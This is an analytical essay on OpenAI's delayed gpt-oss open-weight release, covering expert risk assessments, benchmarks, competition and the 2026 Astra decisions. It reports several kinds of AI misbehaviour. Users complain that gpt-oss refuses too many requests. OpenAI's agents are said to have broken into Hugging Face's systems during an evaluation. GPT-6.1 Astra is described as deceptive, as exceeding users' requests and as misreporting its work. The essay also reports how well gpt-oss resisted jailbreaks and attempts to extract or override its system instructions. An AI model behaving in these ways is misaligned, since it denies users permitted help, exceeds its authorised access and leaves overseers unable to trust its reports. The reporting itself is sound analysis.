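Open models have since improved considerably. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, the best open model the institute tested in 2026, got as far as Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The institute did not retest gpt-oss, and its networks differ from the ones on which gpt-oss scored 0%. But a developer applying only the marginal test in 2026 could justify releasing a model much more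 capable of hacking than OpenAI could have in August 2025.

### What outside experts made of the process

Several people worry about open models but approved of how OpenAI had tested this one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quoted, credited the company with fine-tuning the model, getting useful outside feedback and disclosing which recommendations it had rejected. He also recalled that OpenAI had once committed to testing all its frontier models this rigorously, had not kept the commitment and had then quietly dropped it. David Manheim, who opposes open releases of frontier models, thought OpenAI had acted "as responsibly as possible; a very low bar". He thought gpt-oss was unlikely to add much to what people could already get from other providers without monitoring, and that those providers' models could already enable bioterrorism.

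Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the biology results in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*. He was reasonably happy with the tests and thought OpenAI had chosen its reviewers fairly, but he did not believe the results ruled out High capability. He thought there was perhaps a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in hindsight count as High, and about a 35% chance for o3, which OpenAI had used as its example of a model safely below that threshold. He agreed that gpt-oss did not help with biology much more than other open models did, but he thought the absolute level of danger mattered more for avoiding a race to the bottom.

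Greenblatt still tentatively supported the release. He guessed that it would cause about 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism on average across possible outcomes, most of which involve no attack, but would save more lives in the longer run, partly by helping safety researchers. A commenter with laboratory experience replied that no existing test could settle the matter, because making a biological weapon takes manual skills that are hard to write down and harder to test with written questions, such as pipetting without contaminating the sample.

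## What the released model and later events say about quality and competition

### Whether OpenAI had time to retrain the model

If OpenAI found a serious fault just before the planned July launch, as Yuchen Jin had heard, it had 25 days to repair the model before releasing it on 5 August. In principle, it could have retrained the model from scratch. OpenAI reported in the model card that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours (an H100 is an Nvidia chip used to train AI). About 3,500 of these chips running without pause could have repeated the run in 25 days. OpenAI would also have needed time to test the result, and keeping ten days for that would have raised the number of chips to about 5,800. Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the computing cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million, so money was not much of an obstacle.

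This calculation may make retraining look easier than it was. OpenAI reported the 2.1 million hours in its account of pretraining, when a model first learns from a large body of text. It gave no separate figure for post-training, which taught gpt-oss to reason, use tools and refuse dangerous requests.

The safety paper is better evidence, and it counts against a complete retraining. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the near-final checkpoint they tested had "similar final capabilities", and SecureBio had finished its part of the testing before 11 July. Unless the paper describes its checkpoints loosely, a model much like the released one already existed when Altman postponed the launch.

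OpenAI may still have made a smaller repair. It could have repeated some post-training to change when the model refuses or how well it follows instructions, without much affecting its biology scores. The fault could also have been in how the model handles conversations. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on conversations in a format called harmony, and warned developers that the model needs this format to perform at its best. Nobody has reported that harmony was broken in July, but a fault of that kind could be serious and embarrassing and still take only days to fix, which would fit Jin's story.

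### Strengths and weaknesses at release

In its launch announcement, OpenAI said that gpt-oss-120b matched or beat o4-mini in competitive programming, general problem solving and software tool use, and did even better in competition mathematics and on health questions. OpenAI was slightly more cautious in the model card, writing that the model "approaches" o4-mini. With tools, gpt-oss-120b solved 97.9% of the problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. It also scored 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software.

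This was better than Warren's sources had suggested in July, when they called the model "similar to o3 mini". But OpenAI released two models, and it described the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, as about equal to o3-mini. Warren's sources may have tried that one or an early version of the larger one, or their comparison may have been rough, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI used the delay to improve the model.

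The models did worse on factual recall and on protecting system instructions. System instructions are the standing rules a business gives a chatbot it has built, and customers should not be able to read or override them.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA), answered correctly | 16.8% | 6.7% | 23.4% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA), answered wrongly | 78.2% | 91.4% | 75.0% |
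| Questions about people (PersonQA), answered wrongly | 49.1% | 53.2% | 36.1% |
| Kept the system instructions secret | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Obeyed the system instructions when a user tried to override them | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |

OpenAI expected the factual errors because smaller models hold less knowledge and the models could not search the web during the tests. It could not explain why the models were worse at protecting system instructions, and wrote that this needed more research. Both models resisted known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) about as well as o4-mini did.

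These scores don't show what changed during the delay, because OpenAI published no results for the version it had planned to launch in July. That version may have had the same strengths, and the same or worse weaknesses. Aidan Clark had said the team wanted a model it was proud of "along every axis", yet OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August even though it gave away its system instructions in about one test in six. A similar lapse in reliability would therefore probably not have stopped the July launch.

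The release also left the June delay unexplained. Altman had blamed it on something "unexpected and quite amazing", but OpenAI did not identify any such result in the model card or the announcement. Dimitri von Rutte, one of the people Mowshowitz quoted, called gpt-oss "probably the most standard MoE transformer that ever was" (MoE stands for mixture-of-experts, a design Kimi K2 also uses). Mowshowitz thought the real advances were in the data and the details of training. One visible achievement is how compact the models are. OpenAI compressed most of the weights to about four bits each and did the post-training in that form, so the larger model runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Altman could have meant this, but that is only a guess.

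### What early users disliked

Many early users complained that gpt-oss refused too many requests and had too little knowledge. In one of the posts Mowshowitz collected, Sherveen Mashayekhi said he typed in lyrics from "Gangsta's Paradise" and could not get the model to identify them. It suggested other songs instead. A user called phil111 found that gpt-oss-20b had far less general knowledge than Google and Mistral models of similar size, and accused OpenAI of removing it to protect ChatGPT from competition. Another user, Kalomaze, guessed that OpenAI had trained mostly on synthetic text (text written by other models) to avoid copyright trouble.

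Thin knowledge mainly results from pretraining, which OpenAI had almost certainly finished before July. Refusals come from post-training, which it could have repeated during the delay. What users noticed is largely consistent with OpenAI having spent those weeks making the model more cautious. But Mowshowitz had a simpler explanation, that an open model needs stricter defaults because it is exposed to more kinds of attack, and OpenAI had known this since March.

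The companies hosting the model may have caused some of the disappointment. Havard Ihle ran the same benchmark on gpt-oss-120b through two sets of providers and got 35.5% from one and 40.2% from the other. Ihle warned that the model's mediocre results elsewhere might partly reflect bad setups.

In October 2025, OpenAI released another open-weight model, gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned to classify text by a developer's own rules. Its timing is weak evidence about the July decision because the gpt-oss weights were already public. In 2026, a user on OpenAI's forum was still asking for a general successor trained on much more data and fluent in 32 core languages (*Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*).

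### Whether gpt-oss beat its rivals

OpenAI's general capability charts compared gpt-oss only with its own models. If it had held the model back to outdo Kimi K2, it would have had good reason to publish charts showing that it had succeeded. In the announcement, OpenAI claimed a lead over "similarly sized open models", which excludes K2 because it has a trillion parameters. Altman went further and called gpt-oss "the best and most usable open model in the world". Fortune (2025) reported on launch day that OpenAI said the model pushed the frontier of reasoning in open-source AI.

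The users Mowshowitz quoted disagreed sharply. Taelin, a programmer, tested the models "for a bit" and said gpt-oss-120b was definitely smarter than Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3. Riccardo Spagni called it "atrociously bad" compared with K2 and two Qwen models. A third user, Isopropylpod, said it ranked below the largest Qwen models in outside tests, and sometimes below much smaller ones. These were quick impressions from people with different tasks, and they suggest the model was strong at reasoning for its size but not clearly the best overall.

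That falls short of the clear lead that the competitive explanation predicts. OpenAI may have tried to pull ahead and failed, but the safety paper makes even that doubtful. If a checkpoint from before 11 July was about as capable as the released model, the model improved little in the extra weeks. Wallace and colleagues had a reason to stress the similarity, since their safety results would matter less if the final model were much stronger than the one they tested.

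Competition better explains why OpenAI released an open model at all than why it delayed the release. Heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models* described the release as an apparent response to Chinese rivals but attributed the July postponement to security concerns, and these two accounts are compatible.

Altman's October 2022 email to the board, which Willison quoted, is likewise about the decision to release, since he hoped an early open model would discourage rivals. OpenAI did not act on this argument at the time and published no open language model for almost three years. By July 2025, rivals had already released several strong open models. Altman did not argue in the email that only an excellent model would discourage rivals, although that could have been a reason for OpenAI to wait.

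### Two days before GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5, its new flagship, on 7 August, two days after gpt-oss. Mowshowitz, who needed several days to gather reactions to a new model, titled his review *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. A company seeking the most attention for its open model would hardly have released it so close to GPT-5. If OpenAI had launched gpt-oss in mid-July as planned, it would have had about three weeks before GPT-5 dominated the coverage.

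The timing may have helped OpenAI commercially. Naveen Rao had predicted in the spring that OpenAI would not let its open model compete with its paid ones, and OpenAI would lose fewer sales by giving away a model close to o4-mini once it had GPT-5, a much better model, to sell. GPT-5's launch could also have served as a deadline, because a model advertised as close to o4-mini would have looked dated afterwards. Either reason could explain why OpenAI released gpt-oss in early August, but not why it cancelled the July launch, unless it had already planned to release the two models close together. Nobody has produced evidence of such a plan.

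### The Astra decisions of 2026

A year later OpenAI slowed down another model for safety reasons and gave much more detail. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical is the level above High in the Preparedness Framework, and a model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

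On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company was reacting partly to an incident in which its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation.

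*Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, gives OpenAI's evidence. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the user's computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI therefore judged the model Critical. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into harmful hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August, and it released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The release came 27 days after OpenAI announced the pause, close to the 25-day delay of gpt-oss.

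On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It confirmed this only after the Wall Street Journal had published the news. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what users had asked. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done.

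These decisions show that OpenAI will sometimes make real sacrifices for safety, which makes it somewhat easier to believe that it did so in July 2025. The circumstances were very different, though. In 2026 OpenAI was responding to a break-in at another company, and its own framework required stronger safeguards. In July 2025 it had reported no incident or dangerous result involving the open model. Announcing that a model is dangerous can also be good publicity. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, introduced Astra as a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* described the slowdown as possibly the first that a leading laboratory had publicly made over cybersecurity, but left open whether financial ambitions would override safety concerns.

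OpenAI also disclosed more about Astra in 2026 than it had about the open-weight model in 2025. With Astra, it named the threshold, described the tests and listed what it had paused. In July 2025, Altman mentioned only "high-risk areas", and OpenAI gave no more detail even after the release. It may have had no alarming result to report, only checks it had not finished, or it may just have had a lower standard of disclosure at the time.

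In its statement of 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it had set out plans in June 2025 for stronger safeguards and more testing as its models approached High capability in biology. The company was therefore already worried about biology a month before Altman postponed gpt-oss. This makes a safety review in July more believable, but it also means that the concern was not new.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also provides an example of a problem that would fit both Altman's explanation and Jin's rumour. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is dangerous, and few customers would want it.
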